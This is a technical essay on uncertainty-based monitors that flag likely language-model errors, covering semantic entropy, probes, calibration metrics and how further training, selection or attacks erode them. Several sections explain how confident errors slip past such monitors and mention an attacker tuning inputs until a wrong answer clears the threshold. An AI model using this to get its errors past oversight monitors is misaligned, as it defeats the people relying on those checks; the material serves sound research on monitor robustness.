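# Uncertainty-based monitors under optimization pressure

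## What an uncertainty monitor is and what it means for one to survive

An uncertainty-based monitor flags, defers or blocks a language model's answer when a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the prose alone seldom reveals an error. But many models give less probable answers, or answers that vary more between samples, on questions they get wrong. A monitor uses that correlation to detect likely errors without needing the correct answers at the time of use.

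The correlation between uncertainty and error may not last. Training the model further, selecting among its outputs or attacking it may weaken the correlation, or may shift all the uncertainty values while leaving the correlation intact. Optimization pressure is any training, selection or attack that favours outputs or models by a score related to the monitor's signal, whether or not anyone intends it.

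### A system that hands questions back

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that read images and text, answered each question 15 times at a setting that lets the answers vary. Each model then compared its own answers in pairs and grouped those with the same meaning. If the answers were scattered over many groups, the system rejected the question, which in a clinic would stay with the radiologist. Without the monitor, GPT-4o was right 51.7% of the time. With the stricter of two cut-offs, it answered 334 of the 706 questions and was right on 76.3% of those.

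In one of the errors that got through, GPT-4o was asked about a scan and gave the same wrong answer, "Noncontrast MRI", on every try. The scatter was zero, so the answer passed. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer to which the signal assigns low uncertainty.

Researchers call the general scheme selective answering, or selective prediction. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a risk score $r(x)$ for each question $x$ and a threshold $\tau$. The system answers if $r(x) \le \tau$ and abstains otherwise. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. To set the threshold, the operator takes questions with known answers, chooses a tolerable error rate, say 5%, and picks the largest $\tau$ that keeps the error rate on the answered questions within that limit.

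A monitor's miss rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, which is easy to confuse with the share of passed answers that are wrong. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports test results that give both rates. The model answered 1,218 prompts and got 89 of them (7.3%) wrong. Accepting the 80% of answers with the highest confidence passed 975 answers, 25 of which were wrong. So 2.6% of the passed answers were wrong, and the miss rate was 28% (25 of 89).

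Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work this out for a language model backed by a queue of human experts. Let a wrong answer cost $c_e$, and let one more review cost $M$, counting both the expert's time and the delay it causes for later questions. If the model is right with probability $h$ at the observed level of confidence, then accepting its answer costs $c_e(1-h)$ on average. The system should therefore defer whenever

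$$h < 1 - \frac{M}{c_e}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the system should defer everything on which the model is less than 90% accurate. As the queue fills and $M$ rises, this threshold falls. The rule requires $h$, the actual frequency with which the model is right. A monitor produces only a score, which can substitute for $h$ only as long as the relation between the two holds.

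### Five signals

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads that probability. For a question $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already on the page,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while one at 0.99 and another at 0.01 give 0.06. An answer of twenty tokens has twenty such values, and a monitor must boil them down to one number, for instance the mean or the maximum.

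Sequence probability uses only the $T$ tokens that the model actually wrote, and multiplies their probabilities together:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

This product shrinks with length. Five tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, though each token is equally certain. The usual remedy is to use $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ instead, which is 0.9 in both cases. Perplexity, a common measure in work on training, is one divided by this quantity. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this length normalization has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

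Token entropy and sequence probability both mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about anything that matters. To remove this effect Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy. The procedure first samples several answers to the same question. It then puts two answers in one group if each entails the other, a judgment that it leaves to a second language model. Finally it adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

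$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x).$$

When token probabilities are not available, $p(c \mid x)$ can be estimated as $n_c/N$, where $n_c$ is the number of the $N$ samples in group $c$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well.

Here is the calculation for ten samples. Ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and suppose that six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

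$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Without grouping by meaning, the entropy would be too high. For example, if the six Canberra answers came in three wordings, each used twice, and the Sydney answers all shared one wording, the entropy over distinct strings would be 1.56. The radiology study used base-10 logarithms, which would turn 0.90 into 0.39, so this answer would pass the study's lenient cut-off of 0.6 but fail its strict cut-off of 0.3.

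The formula does not take into account whether an answer is true. Six answers for Sydney and three for Canberra would also score 0.90, and ten for Sydney would score 0, the best possible score. Semantic entropy is also expensive. The radiology study used 15 answers per question, which required up to 210 comparisons, and these accounted for $0.61 of the total cost of about $0.72 per question. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, used a better statistical estimate of the entropy to match the detection quality of Farquhar and colleagues with 59% as many samples.

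Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model writes out to express how likely it is to be correct, such as "I am 80% sure". It takes almost no extra computation and works with any model that can follow the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt and that it can be accurate when the model's internal probabilities are far off, or the reverse.

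The last signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Activations are the numbers the network computes on its way to the next token. Phillips and colleagues use the simplest sort of probe, which converts a weighted sum of activations into a probability. Fitting the weights requires questions whose answers have already been marked right or wrong, so the probe is the only one of the five signals that needs labels. *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local devices, used a probe to select which 10% of queries to hand to a person. On a set of reasoning tasks, wrong answers then remained on 4.9% of queries, compared with 7.6% when the selection was based on sequence likelihood.

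### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. It is calibrated if its numbers match how often answers are right, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It ranks well if right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the size of the bin:

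$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

For ranking the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of drawing it, but the quantity itself is a simple probability. Draw one right answer $x^+$ and one wrong answer $x^-$ at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence $s$, with a tie counting as half:

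$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\right).$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what coin flips would achieve.

Two toy models show how much ECE and AUROC can differ. The first, the flat model, gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. But every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and a threshold can only pass all of its answers or none.

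The inflated model is also right 70% of the time, but its confidence is 0.99 on right answers and 0.95 on wrong ones. With ten equal bins, both values fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.978 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0.278. ECE depends somewhat on the binning, and bins narrow enough to separate the two values give 0.292. Either way, the probabilities are very poorly calibrated. But the AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 0.97 stops every error without holding back any right answers.

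Real models resemble both. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes several model families with a high ECE despite strong ranking, much like the inflated model. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated the opposite case, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% required discarding 52% of its correct answers. The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, and it drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

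So ranking matters most for a monitor. Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. Adjustments that keep the order of the scores, such as temperature scaling, change the ECE but not the AUROC, so they can't make the flat model useful.

AUROC figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, then averages over questions. Most work on selective answering instead pools answers from all the questions. A system that picks the best of several answers has to rank answers to the same question, but a monitor that decides which questions go to a person has to rank answers across questions. A signal can be good at one kind of ranking and mediocre at the other.

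### Three tests of survival

Suppose a developer fits a monitor to a model and then trains the model further. Determining whether the monitor has survived involves three questions, which can have different answers.

Comparing the AUROC before and after training gives a first indication of whether the signal still ranks errors below correct answers. This comparison is incomplete because AUROC averages over the whole range of scores, whereas a strict monitor passes only high-confidence answers. If training turns a few low-confidence errors into very confident ones, the AUROC may hardly change while the answers that the monitor passes become noticeably less accurate. For this reason, Phillips and colleagues warn that a strong AUROC does not guarantee reliable answering at strict error targets.

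Training can raise a monitor's miss rate at the old threshold without changing how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If a model scores its right answers at 0.8 and its wrong ones at 0.5, a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 misses no errors. If training then turns this model into the inflated model, which scores its wrong answers at 0.95, the monitor passes every error. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC is unchanged.

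The radiology study contains a realistic version of this problem, caused by a change of model rather than further training. At a cut-off of 0.3, the monitor missed 79 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers (23%). The later GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate overall, and its answers varied less between attempts. At the same cut-off, the monitor missed 158 of GPT-4.1's 319 wrong answers (50%). (These counts sum the study's results for its two datasets. They put GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions the monitor let through at 68.3%, which agrees with the reported gain of 13.5 points, so the 63.8% in the abstract looks like a misprint.) An operator who upgraded the model and kept the cut-off would have doubled the miss rate. Wienholt and colleagues advise setting thresholds separately for each model.

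The miss rate is a better measure here than the number of errors that escape, because training usually changes accuracy too. If a model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and the miss rate is 20%, 60 errors get past the monitor. If training cuts the errors to 100 and raises the miss rate to 50%, only 50 get past, so users see slightly fewer errors even though the monitor catches a much smaller share of them. Phillips and colleagues address the same issue by tuning a threshold to a target error rate $\alpha$ and reporting the average distance between $\alpha$ and the error rate on new questions, which they call target calibration error.

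Whether new labels can repair a monitor depends on what was lost. If the ranking is intact, a modest number of newly labelled answers is enough to set a new threshold. If the ranking has degraded, a developer can fit a new probe, which will work to the extent that the activations still differ between right and wrong answers. If right and wrong answers now get the same score, more labels cannot make that score distinguish them.

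The right labels are hard to get. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, a label arrives only when an expert reviews a question, so the answers that the system accepts, including its confident errors, are never labeled. If the system tracks its accuracy with a simple running average, the estimate can be too high early on. The system then stops deferring to the expert and no longer collects the labels that would have corrected the estimate. Their algorithm instead treats each confidence level as unreliable, and defers, until enough reviews have accumulated. It assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant, which further training of the model would violate. Someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers to find out how many are wrong.

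### How training puts pressure on the signal

Most of the pressure comes from training done after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments, typically about which of two answers is better, and train a separate reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People who compare answers respond to tone and assurance as well as truth, and the reward model learns from all of these. It does not directly reward the language model for keeping its confidence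 in line with its accuracy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly published models, introduced the name. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the key; for an instruction such as a formatting constraint, it tested whether the text complied. A correct response received 10 points and an incorrect one received 0, and training used roughly 30,000 prompts. A persuasive but wrong response is much less likely to fool this kind of check than a human judge. But the reward still doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer the model was sure of, and a hesitant error scores the same as a confident one.

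Both methods commonly include a penalty that holds the trained model near its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the frozen starting model and $r$ for the reward, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

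The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift. In the Tulu 3 experiments, a lower $\beta$ let the model drift further, and further drift typically brought lower average scores across benchmarks.

In principle the penalty also protects a monitor, because a model that stays close to its old probabilities keeps similar entropies, but this protection can be weak. If the starting model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training raises the first, correct answer to 0.95, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20, a large change for any threshold. The divergence is 0.33. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value for the final 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, the penalty is 0.017 points, while the expected reward rises by 3.5. Some developers drop the penalty. Wang and colleagues did so in their experiments, citing earlier findings that it interferes with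 optimization.

Optimization pressure affects a monitor's signal in four ways, and in one of them nobody targets the signal. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, therefore describes only part of the danger to monitors.

On that route, the damage is a side effect of training for something else. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the correctness of mathematical answers, accuracy on test questions rose steadily, but right answers were ranked above wrong ones less reliably. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write, "Training optimizes what we measure, and we (generally) do not measure calibration." They went through the public documentation of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

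A second route is to reward the signal itself, in which case Goodhart's law applies directly. A developer may reward low entropy in the hope that a more confident model will be correct more often, reward stated probabilities that match outcomes, or include a probe's score in the training objective.

The third route is selection, which doesn't change the model's weights. A system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence, or a developer compares several versions of a model and releases the one whose uncertainty scores look best. Either way, the selected answers or models have more of whatever improves the score, whether knowledge or misplaced confidence, than the average candidate.

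The fourth is an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer to get past the monitor and alters the input or the model until that answer's score clears the threshold.

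## Which errors the signals catch before anyone optimizes against them

We can only measure how much a monitor loses under optimization pressure if we know what it caught beforehand. On short factual questions, the better signals have an AUROC between about 0.65 and 0.9, but on some other tasks the same signals do no better than chance. Much of this variation seems to come from how often a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt.

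Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2024 paper made semantic entropy widely known, aimed it at confabulations, wrong answers that a model makes up more or less arbitrarily and that therefore change from sample to sample. They drew ten answers per question, according to Ciosek and colleagues. The researchers who developed the method never claimed that it would catch errors a model repeats, and Tan, Sun and colleagues point out in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that comparing samples works poorly on them. Later studies mostly test the method on errors of every kind, which is harder and closer to the conditions in which a monitor is used.

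### Short factual questions

Phillips and colleagues tested four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options). Each model answered each question once at a low temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and a language model marked the answer right or wrong. They computed semantic entropy from ten more answers sampled at a higher temperature. The probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly, using its activations just before the answer began.

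The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy alone and, after the arrow, of a score that combines it with the probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 → 0.863 | 0.737 → 0.702 | 0.688 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 → 0.910 | 0.717 → 0.722 | 0.648 → 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 → 0.785 | 0.777 → 0.761 | 0.701 → 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 → 0.796 | 0.811 → 0.791 | 0.772 → 0.628 |

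Across the models, semantic entropy averaged 0.826 on TriviaQA, 0.760 on BioASQ and 0.702 on MedicalQA, where the models got only about a fifth of the questions right. The probe alone averaged 0.801, 0.721 and 0.659. Sequence likelihood was weaker, averaging 0.62 to 0.66, and depended heavily on the model. On TriviaQA it reached 0.783 for Ministral but only 0.504 for Gemma.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe to an entropy-based signal generally helps. It clearly helps sequence likelihood, though nearly all of the combination's performance comes from the probe. On TriviaQA the combination averages 0.806, hardly better than the probe alone. The evidence is weaker for semantic entropy, where adding the probe raised the AUROC in five of the twelve cells and lowered it in seven. One possible reason is that the researchers fitted the combining rule on the same questions as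 the probe. A probe looks better on those questions than it really is, so the rule may have given it too much weight. Each cell also rests on only 150 test questions, and the drop for Llama on TriviaQA is smaller than the statistical noise. The gain for Qwen on TriviaQA and the loss for Ministral on MedicalQA are harder to attribute to chance.

The benefit at strict error targets was just as uneven. With semantic entropy alone, Gemma's actual error rate on TriviaQA missed its target by 21.5 percentage points on average, and adding the probe cut this to 5.7. But the combination came closer to the target in only five of the twelve cells, so a developer would have to test it on their own model and questions.

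### Why other studies report much lower scores

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy, tested on one model, Mistral-7B, with seven pooled question sets. A classifier that combined 31 measurements of the model's behaviour, including semantic entropy, reached 0.812.

Uncertainty signals work poorly on some of the seven sets. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so the samples can only disagree between two answers, and even the full classifier scored just 0.541 when Bera and colleagues trained and tested it on that set alone. It scored 0.563 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that have no answer. Mistral consistently made up answers to these questions instead of declining, and showed no uncertainty when it did. The classifier did better on questions about obscure people and things, scoring 0.713.

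The marking method probably lowered the AUROC scores too. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as right only if its numerical similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.85. A correct answer within a long sentence can fall below that threshold, and random marking mistakes pull an AUROC towards 0.5.

The combined score of 0.812 also needs some care, because the classifier's best score on any single set was 0.751. The classifier may have learned in part to recognize which set a question came from, which would help it predict errors because Mistral's error rate ranged from 27% on BoolQ to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. It also had far more examples to learn from when the sets were pooled. A monitor that sees only one kind of question would gain nothing from telling the sets apart.

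Uncertainty signals also score low on other tests, for reasons that have little to do with marking. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on it, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Models learn the misconceptions in training and state them confidently. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) tests whether invented names, dates and citations can be detected token by token in long answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Token entropy scored 0.51 and a simple probe scored 0.90.

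*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that token entropy and token probability were at or near chance at detecting errors in step-by-step reasoning in most of the models it covered. In one Qwen3-4B model that reasons at length before answering, peak token entropy had an AUROC of 0.308, meaning that faulty reasoning usually had lower peak entropy than sound reasoning.

### The same wrong answer every time

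*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked "What is a third divided by a half?" The model treated "a third" as 3, divided it by 0.5 and answered 6, but the correct answer is two-thirds. The other samples used the same mistaken division, so the semantic entropy was zero.

No threshold can catch an error with zero semantic entropy, because no answer can score lower than zero. If a share $z$ of a model's errors have zero entropy, the monitor catches at most $1 - z$ of the errors, and only by rejecting every question on which the samples disagree at all. Ten samples also leave little room for finer tuning, because the smallest disagreement, nine answers against one, already gives an entropy of 0.33.

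This also limits how low an operator can push the error rate. Suppose 40% of questions score zero and the model is wrong on 10% of those. Even at the strictest threshold, 10% of the passed answers will be wrong. Phillips and colleagues observed such a limit for Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting almost everything. For Qwen on TriviaQA, they found that many right and wrong answers scored zero. The probe still gave these answers different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier.

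A model can be uncertain and still score zero. If it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all show that answer with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Drawing more samples would expose some of these cases but take more compute.

How common confident errors are depends on how they are defined. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) counted an error as confident if all the sampled answers fell into one meaning group. Across seven datasets and four models, the share of errors that met this definition ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy accordingly scored only 0.48 to 0.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

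The 99% figure probably overstates how often the answers repeated. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by numerical similarity instead of checking whether each entailed the other, so two answers that differ in a single digit or name can look nearly identical. When they used a version of entropy that keeps small differences in similarity, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75. The answers did vary in ways related to error, but the grouping had hidden this variation.

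Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used a stricter test on 22,267 factual questions, defining a confident error as a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 0.95. By their count, confident errors made up 5% to 16% of the errors of five instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) and 1% or less of the errors of the same models before that training. On resampling, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer for 68% of their confident errors.

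Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the untuned models and 0.51 on the tuned ones. The second figure is hard to generalize to other tuned models, because the instruction-tuned models tested by Phillips and colleagues scored between 0.65 and 0.88. Huang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which makes answers vary less, and they describe the sampling as covering the confident errors. Either could explain part of the difference.

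For an operator, the most useful definition of a confident error is one that gets past a well-chosen threshold. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured such errors on questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked plainly. They asked the same questions in a slightly different setting, for example after a message in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the new errors. They then chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still passed, depending on the model, the dataset and the signal. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found rates of 9% to 43%. These are errors on facts the model knew, and the rates for facts it never learned could differ.

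In long texts, confident errors tend to follow other errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the fabrications that directly followed it, in four Qwen3 models. The later fabrications had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858).

Tan and colleagues tested detection of self-consistent errors, where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on all others. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary between samples, while self-consistent errors hardly do. The drop was much smaller for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, which scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the rest.

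With figures like these one can work out how the mix of errors affects the overall score. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if a share $q$ of the errors are self-consistent, and the right answers are the same in both comparisons,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{varied}},$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC on self-consistent errors and $A_{\text{varied}}$ the AUROC on the others. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, the two values were 0.46 and 0.88. The overall AUROC would be 0.80 if 20% of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 at 50% and 0.50 at 90%. Differences in $q$ alone could therefore produce most of the range of scores that different studies report.

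### How a better model can have a worse monitor

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a monitor catches 80 of the errors. That 80% catch rate is within the range Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found. The model was uncertain on the 80 errors the monitor caught and confident on the 20 it missed. Further training can change these numbers in several ways.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Catch rate |
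|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Training corrects 60 uncertain errors | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Training makes 30 uncertain errors confident | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Training corrects 50 and makes 15 confident | 15 | 35 | 30% |

If training corrects 60 uncertain errors, accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, and the same 20 errors reach users as before. The catch rate still falls from 80% to 50%, because the 20 errors the monitor misses are now half of the 40 that remain. The catch rate falls whenever training removes a larger share of the uncertain errors than of the confident ones.

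If training instead turns 30 uncertain errors into confident ones, the catch rate is also 50%, but 50 errors reach users. The catch rate alone can't distinguish this from the harmless case. The last row is perhaps the most misleading, because the model makes half as many errors as before and so looks much better on any accuracy benchmark, yet 35 errors get past the monitor, up from 20.

The AUROC can fall even if training does not change the score of any remaining error. Suppose the 20 missed errors are self-consistent and the others are not, and use the values for Llama on science questions. Correcting 60 uncertain errors raises $q$ from 20% to 50%, which lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67 if the distribution of scores for correct answers stays the same. A drop in AUROC after training therefore does not show that training made any error more confident. To find out, a developer has to compare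 scores on the same questions before and after training.

Comparisons between existing models show both patterns. The upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 in the radiology study resembles the third row of the table: the models made about as many errors, but the signal missed twice as many with GPT-4.1. The Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues tested look more like the second row. Varied errors were much rarer in the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, than in the smallest, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Models of different sizes differ in more than training time, so this is only indirect evidence of how further training affects a single model.

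## Preference training and the rise of overconfidence

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people like, and its objective has no explicit term for confidence. Models trained this way still tend to be more confident than their accuracy warrants. One reason is that the objective concentrates probability on answers that score well, which affects token entropy, sequence probability and semantic entropy. The other is that reward models give low scores to hedged wording, which affects the confidence a model states.

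### How a reward turns into a probability

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the probabilities at which this objective peaks. For a single question $x$, the two terms combine into one average over answers drawn from the trained model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

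The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Training cannot change the second term, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So at the optimum, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

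Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns one more point of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor is $e^{1/0.5} = 7.39$, so the first answer ends up with

$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} = 0.92,$$

and the second with 0.08. The 0.6 expressed how likely the model took the answer to be. The 0.92 mixes that belief with how much people like the answer. If the starting model was calibrated and people's liking had nothing to do with truth, answers of this kind are still right 60% of the time, but the model now gives them 92%.

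The new probability can be calibrated if people prefer true answers often enough. Training multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 by 7.39, just as Bayes's rule multiplies prior odds by the strength of new evidence. A factor of 7.39 is justified if the reward model picks the right answer in about 88% of such pairs. But developers choose $\beta$ to control how far the model drifts, not to reflect how reliable the reward model is. At $\beta = 0.05$, the same one-point gap multiplies the odds by about 485 million, which is more than any human judgment could justify. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the pressure better than its size.

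### When errors keep their rank

Whether a monitor can still rank errors after this depends on how the reward gap varies across questions. For example, suppose that before training, on two questions with two possible answers each, the model assigns probability 0.80 to the right answer on the first and 0.60 to the wrong answer on the second. The table shows the probabilities of these two answers after training to the optimum with $\beta = 0.5$.

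| Reward gap in favour of the model's original answer | Right answer (0.80 before) | Wrong answer (0.60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on both questions | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 on the first, 1 on the second | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1 on the first, −1 on the second | 0.97 | 0.17 |

With equal gaps, every answer's log odds rise by the same amount, so the order and the AUROC stay the same. But a threshold of 0.7, which used to stop the error, now lets it through. New labels and a higher threshold would solve the problem.

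In the second row, the wrong answer ranks above the right one, and no new threshold can separate them correctly. This can happen when people like an answer for reasons unrelated to truth, for instance because it repeats a popular misconception. In the third row, the reward favours the truth on both questions, so the model switches to the correct answer on the second question, at 0.83. Preference training can therefore damage or improve the ranking, depending on what the annotators reward.

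Sampling-based monitors can also lose a ranking that the probabilities preserve. With a gap of 1 on both questions and $\beta = 0.1$, the two answers reach probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.99997, which keeps their order. But ten samples would almost always agree on either question, giving both a semantic entropy of zero.

The same arithmetic applies to different wordings of one answer. If annotators prefer a certain style, training concentrates probability on phrasings in that style. Token entropy falls and sequence probability rises, although the model's uncertainty about the facts has not decreased. This affects semantic entropy less.

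### Preference collapse

A perfect reward model would not prevent the concentration. Reward models usually treat the gap between two scores as the log odds that people prefer one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the first. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model does not reproduce these shares even when the reward model represents them exactly, because the formula for the trained model also multiplies in the starting model's probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives one of two answers a probability of 90%. The trained model gives that answer 95% if 70% of people prefer it, and still gives it 79% if 70% prefer the other.

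In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model gives one answer almost no probability, and training keeps that probability near zero however many people like the answer. In their experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one of two sampled responses, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may be part of the reason, since longer responses have much lower probabilities.

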